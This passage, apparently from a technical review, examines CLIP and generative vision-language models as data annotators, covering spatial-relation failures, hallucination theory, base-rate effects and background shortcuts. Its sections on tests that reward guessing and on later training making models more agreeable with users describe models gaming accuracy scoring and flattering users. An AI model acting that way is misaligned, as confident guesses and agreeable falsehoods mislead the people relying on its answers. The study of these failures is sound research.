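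Prakash and colleagues then applied a linear map from text space to image space to the text vectors, leaving the image vectors unchanged. The correct image then ranked first in 72.3% of cases. The global image vectors must therefore have already contained most of the information needed to tell these scenes apart, but comparing them with CLIP's original text vectors had failed to reveal it, much as in the toy example. The map also brought matching text and image vectors 85% closer together while barely changing the pattern of distances within each space, which suggests that much of the original problem was a difference in orientation between the two spaces.

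The same map raised first-place accuracy only from 8.7% to 9.2% on SugarCrepe, a test whose false captions differ from the true ones by a small edit, such as swapping two objects. So a global vector may well hold which colours and shapes are present but little that a linear map can use to tell which object is where. What'sUp tests this information about position.

Prakash and colleagues also raised first-place accuracy on the shapes to 97.6% by individually matching the objects in the query with those in each candidate. They took the candidates' objects from the written annotations rather than the pixels, so the gain is not evidence about CLIP's image vectors. Their SigLIP baselines equal their CLIP baselines to the last decimal on three datasets. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the SigLIP figures are best ignored until someone explains the match.

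### One vector for every question

LLaVA benefits from the question in its prompt as well as from the patch tokens. To measure the question's effect, Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder like CLIP. They used the vector at the model's last output position as the embedding and trained the model contrastively, so that matching images and texts had a high cosine similarity. The image prompt included the question, for instance whether the dog is to the left or the right of the table. Under the same cosine scoring as CLIP, this model was correct on 95.1% of the left/right pairs in subset A and 100% in subset B.

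When the prompt left out the question and asked only for a representation of the image, the scores fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. The patch tokens were still available and the scoring had not changed. The model had to compress the image into one vector with no indication of which detail would matter, and that vector apparently left out position. Cosine similarity can therefore distinguish left from right if the image vector is made for that question. CLIP makes a single image vector without using any caption, then compares every caption with it.

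Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that a single fixed vector cannot be enough, however good the encoders are. They assume that the encoders can place each image and text anywhere on a sphere of unit vectors, and list four things the space should represent: basic content, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial position, and negation. They claim in the abstract that no such space can represent any two of these correctly, but the proofs they outline cover only the pairs that include basic content.

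The argument about attributes runs as follows. Let x and y be the vectors for a car and a ball. A photograph of both should be close to x and y and far from the vectors z of all other objects, so its unit vector u should maximise

u · x + u · y − Σ u · z

This equals u · (2x + 2y − S), where S is the sum of the vectors for all objects, including x and y. If the vectors are spread evenly enough for S to be close to zero, the best u points along x + y, so a scene with two objects is the sum of its parts. Now add colours. A red car should stay close to a car in general and move a little towards the text "red", whose vector is r. That gives (1 − δ)x + p r, where δ is a small number and p is the size of the shift. A black ball is (1 − δ)y + q b in the same way. Before scaling to unit length, the two together give

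(1 − δ)(x + y) + p r + q b

A black car with a red ball gives the same expression, because addition does not preserve which colour goes with which object. The embeddings of the two scenes therefore have a cosine similarity of 1, and any caption scores the same against both.

Negation fails for a related reason. If "a car" and "a ball" have the unit vectors x and y, and each negated phrase should be as far as possible from the original, then "not a car" must be −x and "not a ball" must be −y. The cosine of the two negated phrases is then (−x) · (−y) = x · y, the same as the cosine of "a car" and "a ball". It should be much higher, because nearly everything is neither a car nor a ball.

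The proof about attributes depends on two main assumptions. Kang and colleagues first assume that each scene is represented by the single best vector. Basic content requires only that the photograph score higher with "car" than with any absent object, and many vectors near x + y meet that requirement, so without this assumption the two scenes could have different vectors. They also assume that "red" shifts every object in the same direction. They report that random deviations from this leave the result intact, but a deviation specific to red cars would break the symmetry. The proof therefore applies to spaces that represent scenes by simple addition, and does not establish impossibility for every space of unit vectors.

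CLIP's actual vectors are not simple sums either. On CLEVR-HOPE, a set of computer-generated scenes, Prakash and colleagues replaced CLIP's vector for a whole description with the average of its vectors for the separate objects. The right image then appeared in the first ten results for only 9.4% of queries, down from 23.0%. CLIP's vector for the whole description must therefore contain something useful that the average lacks, though 23.0% is still poor.

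Kang and colleagues propose computing the cosine between every word token in the caption and every patch token in the image, then giving the resulting table to a small network trained to recognise the patterns of correct matches. CLIP's encoders stay frozen. On a version of What'sUp where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rises from 30.5% for the underlying CLIP model to 63.7%. On a test that swaps the colours of two objects, it rises from 63.1% to 95.7%.

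These results support Li and colleagues' view that the patches contain what the global score misses, and suggest how they do. The table's columns follow the order of the patches, which gives the network each patch's position. CLIP only has to indicate which object is in which patch, and the network can infer "left of" from that. LLaVA's language model also receives position information for its patches. The encoder may therefore represent only the facts from which another model can derive the relation, not the relation itself.

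### Is a high cosine between different images a fault?

Several researchers have proposed a general explanation for the high cosines, called the intra-modal misalignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, distances between CLIP's image embeddings are unreliable because CLIP is trained to match images with texts, and its training does not directly optimize the distances between images. One piece of evidence is that a photograph of a cat is often closer to some photograph of a dog than to another photograph of a cat.

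Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, think that high cosine similarities between cat and dog photographs are normal, because the photographs can share many properties besides the animal, such as a similar sofa. If CLIP's training with captions caused the high similarities, encoders trained on images alone should separate the animals better. Herzog and Wang used photographs of cats and dogs as queries and measured how well each encoder ranked pictures of the same animal above the rest, with 100 as a perfect score. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 87.1, while the image-only encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 81.8 and 84.3. With text queries, CLIP scored 99.3.

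They repeated the check with SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whose training adds an objective for images alone. In both models, the cosine similarities of same-class and different-class pairs overlap almost as much as in CLIP. If the overlap remains after adding an image objective, the lack of one can't be the cause.

A few labelled examples resolve most of the ambiguity. A classifier on CLIP's image vectors is 84.2% accurate with one example of each animal and 99.7% with 16. The vectors stay the same, but the classifier learns which direction separates cats from dogs. Herzog and Wang get a similar effect without examples by keeping only the directions in which the names of ImageNet classes vary most. For CLIP ViT-L/14, this raises the average image retrieval score on 13 datasets from 53.7 to 61.3. The same method lowers the score for recognising the weather in street scenes by 2.3 points, because it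 removes information about everything except the main object.

Herzog and Wang also dispute the theory behind the hypothesis. Suppose that T is a matrix whose rows are d caption vectors in a space of d dimensions, and s lists an image's scores with those captions. Then s = T u, where u is the image's vector, and so

u = T⁻¹ s

An image's scores with the captions determine its vector, and the image vectors determine all the distances between images, so training does not leave those distances free. This requires T to have an inverse, so the caption vectors must be linearly independent. The paper's claim that they only need to be distinct is wrong, because three distinct vectors can lie in one plane. A large collection of captions will probably contain enough independent ones anyway. A more serious limit is that the distances can still be a poor guide to meaning. If no caption's score distinguishes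 left from right, the distances won't either.

CLIP ViT-L/14's vectors have 768 entries, so an image's scores for 768 concepts with linearly independent text vectors contain everything in the global image vector, including details that no single concept name describes. A linear layer trained on these scores can use those details to predict the species, which makes concept leakage easy.

Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly disprove misalignment. They tested recognition and retrieval by class, such as breeds of pet or models of car, rather than pairs that differ in one detail. The experiments do undermine the use of a high cosine similarity as evidence of an error. Two photographs of a dog beside a table are alike in almost every respect, so 0.995 may be a sensible similarity for them. The error in What'sUp is that CLIP gives them the same caption, and only a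 test with captions can detect it.

### Pairs that generative models also get wrong

LLaVA's advantage is largest for left and right. On What'sUp's on/under and front/behind pairs, it gets only 52.4% and 52.9%, and Phi-3-V gets 26.5% on front/behind, which is close to guessing. Depth may be harder to infer from a row of patches than horizontal position, though the experiments don't test that.

MMVP, the benchmark built from CLIP-blind pairs, sets a clearer limit. With captions instead of questions, and with yes/no scoring, LLaVA-1.5 gets 36.0% of the pairs right, compared with 14.0% for CLIP and 50.0% for LLaMA-3-V. When LLaVA-1.5 answers the original questions in words, it gets 25.3%, which is what guessing would give. A change in format lowered LLaVA's score by five points on What'sUp and seems to raise it here, although the caption test also differs in that the model picks an image for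 each caption.

Some of this failure is in the language model. Li and colleagues applied a decoding method that favours words whose probability depends on the image over words the model would have chosen without it. This raised LLaVA-1.5's score on the original questions from 25.3% to 31.3%, a gain of nine pairs, so LLaVA was not using some details that CLIP's encoder had supplied. Tong's group had reached the same score by adding DINOv2 features to a larger LLaVA. For the remaining two thirds of the pairs, the results don't show whether the encoder lost the details or LLaVA can't extract them.

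CLIP sometimes does better than LLaVA-1.5. On COCO-Counterfactuals, a set of automatically constructed image-caption pairs, CLIP gets 87.7% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 gets 57.9%. On a small version of EqBen, another paired test, the figures are 40.0% and 32.9%. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the models and tests they compared, and do not say that generative models are better in general.

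### Choosing between scores and answers

CLIP's score is a sensible first option for labelling the main object in a picture and plain colours, but a bad one for left and right, and probably for any concept that depends on how the parts of a picture are arranged. Training on more captions is unlikely to be an efficient fix. If CLIP is already in use and a few correct labels are available, a small classifier trained on its image vectors may do better than the score for a concept name, as it did for cats and dogs. Labelling details that only the patches contain requires a model that uses the patches.

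A generative model does that, but it needs much more computation. CLIP encodes each image and each concept once, then fills in the table with simple multiplications. For CUB's 11,788 photographs and the 211 concepts in Label-free CBM, that is about 12,000 encodings. A generative model that answers one question at a time has to run about 2.5 million times. Asking several questions at once would reduce the number of runs, but one answer might influence the next.

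LLaVA's good results also come from an easier task than most labelling. In the final version of the experiment, the model compares two captions for the same photograph, exactly one of which is true. Any bias towards answering "yes" raises both probabilities and largely cancels out. That bias does not cancel out in a question about a single concept, such as whether a sparrow has a striped chest, and generative models do give false answers about things that are not in the picture. Where a concept has a natural opposite, it is safer to ask about both and compare the answers, with a third option for photographs in which the relevant feature is hidden.

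Average accuracy can hide these failures, so a useful way to test either annotator is to collect perhaps a hundred pairs of photographs that differ only in the concept in question, have people label them, and count the pairs in which the annotator labels both photographs correctly. The test should include every wording of the question that the project might use, because a few words at the end of the prompt greatly changed the same model's answers about the same on/under pairs.

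## How do hallucinations become false labels?

A generative model can label details that CLIP's score misses, but its hallucinations, which are false or unsupported by the input, read as fluently as its true answers. Rawte, Sheth and Das (2023), in *A Survey of Hallucination in "Large" Foundation Models*, judge output by whether it is factual, and Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, add that the model states incorrect "facts" with high confidence. A label is better judged against its input than against facts in general, because it is a claim about one photograph or one text.

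Suppose a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow from behind, with stripes visible on its back. If the annotator model writes that the back is plain, the label contradicts the photograph. If it writes that the chest is striped, the label is probably true, but nothing in the photograph supports it. Anyone checking that label against a field guide would accept it. It is still a bad label for training a concept extractor, because the student model learns to call a picture of a back a striped chest.

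The striped chest fits neither of the usual categories, intrinsic and extrinsic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls output intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or reality. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead separates claims about things that are not in the image from wrong readings of things that are. The table uses invented examples to apply the simpler distinction between contradicted and unsupported output to three kinds of supervision.

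| Supervision | Contradicts the input | Has no support in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no concept label | "Plain back" for a bird whose striped back is in view | "Striped chest" for a bird seen from behind |
| Caption | "Two sparrows" for a picture of one | "The sparrow is waiting for its mate" |
| Names extracted from a text | "Aspirin" as a drug the patient took, when the text reports that she refused it | "Ibuprofen", when the text never mentions it |

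Rawte and colleagues give a real example of the last kind. A user told GPT-3.5 only that they were writing a paper about the drug Skytrofa. The reply wrongly gave molgradex as another name for the drug and a rare lung disease as the condition it treats. If a project used such output to train a model that finds drugs and diseases in text, the model would be trained on two entities that the text did not contain.

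### Concepts that no photograph can show

When a language model proposes the concepts, it is given only a class name, so its proposals cannot contradict an image, but they can fail in three other ways. A concept can be false of the class, like the bird features that GPT-3 gave for the bird of paradise flower. It can be true but not visible in an image, like a sparrow's song. It can also be visible but irrelevant, like a fence post.

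A false concept does limited damage if the annotator looks at the images properly, because it gets a 0 almost everywhere and is of little use to the final layer. A concept that can't be seen in an image does more damage. Suppose the list for Savannah sparrows includes "buzzing song", and a generative model has to answer yes or no for each photograph. The only sensible way to answer is to identify the species and recall how it sings, so the column becomes a second copy of the species label under the name of a concept. This is concept leakage, and it makes the student look more accurate. An irrelevant concept can do harm even when its labels are correct, because including it in the list lets the student classify sparrows by features such as the fence posts in their photographs.

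### Answers that come from the prompt or the setting

A generative model predicts each word from the image and the preceding text. When the two conflict, the model may follow the text instead of the image. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restyling pictures and adding misleading or distracting text to prompts. Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported no car in one picture, but reported one after such changes. Across the whole test, the hallucination rate of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 29.8% to 36.5%. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) presents HalluScope, a benchmark for distinguishing hallucinations induced by the prompt from those with other causes.

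An ordinary labelling question, such as "Is the sparrow's chest striped or plain?", can mislead in the same way because it presupposes that the chest is in view. Long captions carry a related risk. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) note in *CRoPS* that hallucinations are most likely towards the end of a generated text. A plausible reason is that, by then, each new sentence has to fit a lot of the model's own earlier text as well as the picture.

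A model can also produce false labels because some objects usually occur together. If most training pictures of roads contain cars, a model can report a car whenever it recognises a road. The benchmark POPE tests for this with questions about objects that are not in the picture. According to *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025), POPE chooses these absent objects at random, by how common they are in the whole dataset, or by how often they occur with the objects in the picture, which is called the adversarial method.

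A concept list for sparrows contains features that sparrows and similar birds often have, so nearly every question whose correct answer is "no" is about a plausible feature, as in adversarial questions. An error rate measured on randomly chosen objects is therefore likely to underestimate the error in concept labels.

### Why a well-trained model still invents facts

Kalai and colleagues argue that models can hallucinate even when their training data has no errors. They prove that a model that does badly at deciding whether a given statement is valid must also do badly at writing true statements, even though deciding looks easier than writing.

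Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The training texts follow a distribution p and contain no errors. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

To turn the model into a yes/no checker, accept a text x if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. Then test the checker on a mixture of texts, half from the training distribution and half drawn at random from E. Call its error rate on this test err_iiv, for "is it valid". The theorem states that

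err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the accepted texts.

The proof is short. Because the test is half and half, 2 · err_iiv equals the share of training text that the checker rejects plus the share of false texts that it accepts. Each accepted false text has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false texts accepted is at most the total probability the model gives them. The share of training text rejected is at most δ plus the probability the model gives to all rejected texts. The valid texts among these have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together, and the others are false. Adding everything up gives

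2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ

which is the theorem rearranged.

For example, suppose the training data never give a person's birthday, and the model must name one of 365 dates. With no evidence favoring any date, it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the checker's threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong only on the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

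Standard training keeps δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the difference. A model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its δ would be large. The theorem therefore applies to models that have had only their first training on text, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is not inevitable for later versions.

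For yes/no labels, the theorem is nearly empty. With one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1, which cancels everything that 2 · err_iiv can normally contribute. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for questions with C options and one right answer:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

The term opt is the lowest error that any checker of this kind, built from the same family of models, can reach. With two options the bound becomes err ≥ opt, which means only that a family of models that cannot tell striped chests from plain ones must make mistakes about them. The theorem is much more informative about captions and concept lists, where there are many ways to be wrong.

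It also suggests which concept lists to distrust. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million, so the simple version is a close approximation only for very large training sets. Bird features follow patterns, since related species look alike, so their error rate should be lower. But a language model's training data probably contains many descriptions of the house sparrow and few of an obscure species of antbird, so the model's concepts for the antbird deserve more checking.

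### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after this stage, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how the resulting models are tested. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability q earns q points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit.

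They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess that is correct with probability q then gains q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

The same team's follow-up article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows the effect of ordinary scoring on four strong models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Every model then gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

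The argument shows that guessing is rewarded, but not how much of the hallucination in today's models results from this. Zhou and colleagues give some indirect, mixed evidence from tests of the open model InternVL3.5 at successive stages of training. Between the first version and the one after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, the 14-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate rose from 24.5% to 39.0% on questions that invite it to agree with the user, while its rate on questions about objects fell from 36.8% to 34.1%. The 30- and 38-billion-parameter models changed in the same directions. So later training may make models more agreeable without making them worse at reporting what is in a picture.

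Many labelling projects build the same faulty test into their prompts. An annotator that may answer only "yes" or "no" has no correct answer for the sparrow seen from behind. Adding a "can't tell" option helps only if the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues included questions that models should decline to answer. GPT-5 hallucinated on 68.5% of them, GPT-5.2 on 85.5%, and several LLaVA models on all of them.

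### Rare concepts and the base rate

Most of an annotator's positive labels can be false even if it seldom reports a concept that is absent, because most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose a concept appears in 2% of 10,000 photographs, and the annotator reports it in 90% of the photographs that show it (90% recall) and in 5% of those that don't.

| | Photographs | Labelled "present" | Labelled "absent" |
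|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Concept absent | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 positive labels are true, or about 27%. In general, if π is the share of images with the concept, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of positive labels that are true is

π r / (π r + (1 − π) f)

The annotator labels 94.9% of the photographs correctly, while one that always answers "no" would label 98% correctly. On a benchmark where half the correct answers are "yes", the same recall and false positive rate would make 95% of the positive labels true. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that the labels for a rare concept are correct.

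Better recall hardly increases the share of positive labels that are true, which would be 29% even if the annotator found all 200 photographs. With recall unchanged, halving the false positive rate to 2.5% raises that share to 42%, and reaching 90% requires a rate of about 0.2%.

Fine-grained datasets contain many rare concepts. A feature found in only one of CUB's 200 species occurs in about 59 of the 11,788 photographs. The same annotator would correctly label 53 of these but also mark the feature as present in about 586 photographs that lack it, so only 8% of the positive labels would be true. VLG-CBM avoids much of this error by checking for each concept only in images of the classes for which GPT-3 listed it, where the concept is more common.

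The 490 false positives are also systematic if they come from objects that usually occur together. If most of the false reports of cars are on pictures of roads, the student can learn to detect roads from the "car" column.

### Counting hallucinations in training data

*HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest count of hallucinations in generated training data. It examined the 158,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA without seeing the images. In these examples, 28.1% of the sentences named an object that was not in the picture, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% gave an object a wrong attribute, such as colour or size.

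This count also relied on models. Grounding DINO, the detector that VLG-CBM uses, detected which objects were present, and BLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, was used to check whether the relations and attributes were right. Such scores are often unreliable for relations, as CLIP's results on left and right show, so the 36.0% is weaker evidence than the 28.1%. Error rates were also high when people checked text from other early models. Rawte and colleagues cite a study of video captions that found factual errors in 57.0% of the generated sentences.

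Yu and colleagues then cleaned the data. A parser split each text into claims about objects, relations and attributes. ChatGPT turned each claim into a question, and several generative models, including BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, answered it from the image. ChatGPT deleted any claim that agreed too little with their answers. By the same automatic count, the share of sentences with an absent object fell from 28.1% to 8.3%.

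In a third version, Yu and colleagues also pasted objects into scenes where those objects rarely appear, to weaken the link between objects that usually occur together. To measure the effect on students, they trained two models on each version and had them describe 500 other images that humans had annotated. The table gives the percentage of sentences that named an absent object.

| Student model | Original data | Cleaned data | Cleaned data with added scenes |
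|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.0 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 32.6 | 22.2 | 19.3 |

Removing false sentences clearly helped, and it didn't make the students less capable. MiniGPT-4's total score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,149 to 1,207. Its fall in hallucinations probably overstates the benefit, because MiniGPT-4 was one of the models that voted on which claims to delete from its own training data. mPLUG-Owl is not among the named checkers, so its result is a fairer estimate. It produced about a third fewer sentences that named an absent object. Even after cleaning, about one sentence in five still did so.

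These numbers do not apply directly to current datasets, because most captioning models now receive the image itself. According to *HalDec-Bench* (2026), synthetic captions used in training still frequently contain hallucinations, including wrong counts, attributes and relations as well as invented objects. No one seems to have repeated the removal experiment with captions from a current model, so how much removal would help today is unknown.

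### How far do better models reduce the problem?

Zhou and colleagues report the most detailed recent hallucination rates, from a test of 2,170 questions about images. The newest models they tested date from late 2025. The table shows the percentage of answers counted as hallucinations for questions about whether an object exists, what attributes it has, and how objects relate.

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
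|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 23.0 | 46.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 26.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 28.5 |

Attributes, which make up most of a bird dataset's concepts, improved most, with GPT-5's rate less than half that of the older LLaVA model. Relations have barely improved. Small differences in the table mean little, because the scores for existence and relations are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each category had only 200 questions. The measure matched human judgements on 74% of answers, and it penalises long answers, which may explain some of Gemini's high rates.

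GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly worse overall than their predecessors, which leads Zhou and colleagues to suggest that stronger reasoning can weaken a model's attention to the image. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, since two versions of another model, MiMo-VL-7B, hallucinated less about objects with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Hallucination rates fell from 32.0% to 29.6% in one version and from 33.5% to 29.4% in the other.

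These questions are meant to be hard, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary labelling, but the relative improvement is still useful. Hallucinations about existence fell by about 40% between the LLaVA model and GPT-5. If the annotator in the base-rate example improved by as much, its false positive rate would drop from 5% to 3%. The share of its positive labels that are true would rise from 27% to 38%, so most would still be false.

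Labelling several images in one prompt saves money but seems to make the task harder. On *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 64.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 63.1%.

Text models show even less progress on one kind of invented entity, software packages that they recommend but that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that these packages made up between 3.63% and 5.02% of all package mentions across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in an earlier study, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024.

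GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate per package mention but the lowest per response. It invented a package in 2.15% of its responses, a rate kept low because it refused 31.5% of the prompts. Among the prompts it answered, the rate was about 3.1%, close to that of the other models. An annotator that abstained as often would leave nearly a third of the dataset unlabeled, and the labels it did supply might be no more reliable than those of other models.

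## How do shortcuts enter the labels?

A model that predicts a car whenever it recognises a road has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) mentions two known examples of the cues these rules rely on. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and photographs of cardboard boxes in LAION often have a watermark. Models trained on such data typically predict the label even from a picture that contains only the graffiti or the watermark.

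These cues also appear in training sets of hundreds of millions of web images, because people photograph birds where birds live. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAGE* that captions make this worse by leaving out the background. The caption "a photo of a landbird" doesn't mention the trees behind the bird. Training pulls the vector of the whole picture, including the trees, towards that caption, so the word "landbird" gradually comes to match woodland.

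CLIP's training objective rarely corrects this, because the model only has to separate the right caption from the others in its batch. If the other captions are about shoes, cars and kitchens, the trees identify the landbird caption as well as the beak does. Relying on trees raises the loss only when the batch also contains an exception, such as a duck in a wood. If one web image in a million were such an exception, a batch of 32,768 pairs would include one only about 3% of the time. Stojnić and colleagues add that neural networks tend to rely on simple cues over complex ones, even when the complex ones are more informative.

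### An annotator that looks only at the background

Suppose a project has 20,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background, water or land. One annotator model uses only the background, so it labels every bird on water "waterbird" and every bird on land "landbird". Another uses the bird itself and makes random mistakes on 5% of the photographs.

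| Group | Photographs | Correct, background annotator | Correct, annotator with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Waterbird on land | 500 | 0 | 475 |
| Landbird on water | 500 | 0 | 475 |
| Landbird on land | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Total | 20,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |

Both annotators are 95% accurate, but the first mislabels every bird on an unusual background. Average accuracy is 0.95a + 0.05c, where a is the accuracy on usual backgrounds and c the accuracy on unusual ones, so c can change the average by at most five points. A reviewer who checks 100 random labels will find about five mistakes from either annotator, and will catch the shortcut only by noticing that the first annotator's mistakes all involve birds on unusual backgrounds.

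The two annotators differ in worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group defined by the true label and the cue. It is 0% for the first annotator and 95% for the second. The first annotator's average accuracy also depends entirely on the share of birds in the collection that are on unusual backgrounds. It would fall to 50% if half of them were.

The base-rate problem applies here too. If only 2,000 of the 20,000 birds were waterbirds, about a third of the background annotator's "waterbird" labels would be false.

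CLIP is less extreme but shows the same pattern on Waterbirds, a benchmark that places both waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. Ye and colleagues report that CLIP ViT-L/14 is 88.6% accurate on average but only 27.6% accurate in its worst group. That is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the background is misleading the model. The average can be that high only because the worst group makes up less than about 16% of the test set. ALIGN, a similar model, has a lower average of 72.3% but reaches 50.0% in its worst group. Choosing between the two by average accuracy would therefore favor CLIP, even though its worst-group accuracy is lower.

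Ye and colleagues also give a proof that this kind of bias pushes the model towards the wrong class. The proof assumes that the model gives the right class a probability close to zero. This is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence.

### How often is the background to blame?

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced CounterAnimals, a test with photographs of 45 kinds of animal. It divides them into an easy set and a hard set based on CLIP's accuracy, and the hard set is meant to show animals on unusual backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that the difference in accuracy between the sets measures reliance on the background.

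The researchers grouped the patches of each photograph into regions with similar vectors. They then blocked CLIP from using each region in turn and recorded how far its score for the predicted class fell. If the regions that caused the largest drops lay mainly outside the animal, they counted the mistake as a background error.

CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background errors made up only 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set. They affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. Confusion between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of the mistakes on CounterAnimals.

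CLIP may still rely on backgrounds, because a count of errors leaves out labels that are right for the wrong reason. In one photograph, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel from the water around it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. It hardly changed for three classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others. Flaws in the edited pictures may explain some of the fall, but probably not such large differences between classes.

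The two results are compatible. In ordinary photographs the background usually matches the label, so it causes few errors, even though many of the correct labels may depend on it. The labels become unreliable when a project applies the same annotator to photographs from somewhere else.

### Do larger models rely less on these cues?

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public CLIP-type models. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the models had to tell blonde hair from other hair, and the misleading cue was the person's gender. On UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, they had to tell city cars from country cars, and the misleading cues were the background and an accompanying object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means a higher value always goes with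 a better score and 0 means no relationship.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising things in general, but not at resisting two misleading cues at once. On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where both cues agreed with the right answer and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models become better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Data may help in both because a larger collection contains more exceptions to the usual pairings, such as ducks in woods.

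The evidence that larger models do worse is weak. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model's accuracy on its worst UrbanCars group was 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Some individual differences were large, with one SigLIP 2 model at 82.4% and its larger version at 34.4%. Prompt wording also matters, since the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with a different set of 80 templates.

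An ImageNet score is a poor basis for choosing a model to label data. Three of the models scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the UrbanCars group where each did worst.

### Ambiguous words, written text and accompanying objects

These tests can find only the cues that their designers thought of. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for unexpected cues with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Discover-then-Name uses to split CLIP's image vectors into components. For each ImageNet class, they estimated how much each component usually contributes to a picture's score for the class name. Then, in pictures of other things that scored highly for that name, they flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual value. They inspected the flagged components by hand and listed 232 failure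 cases of four kinds.

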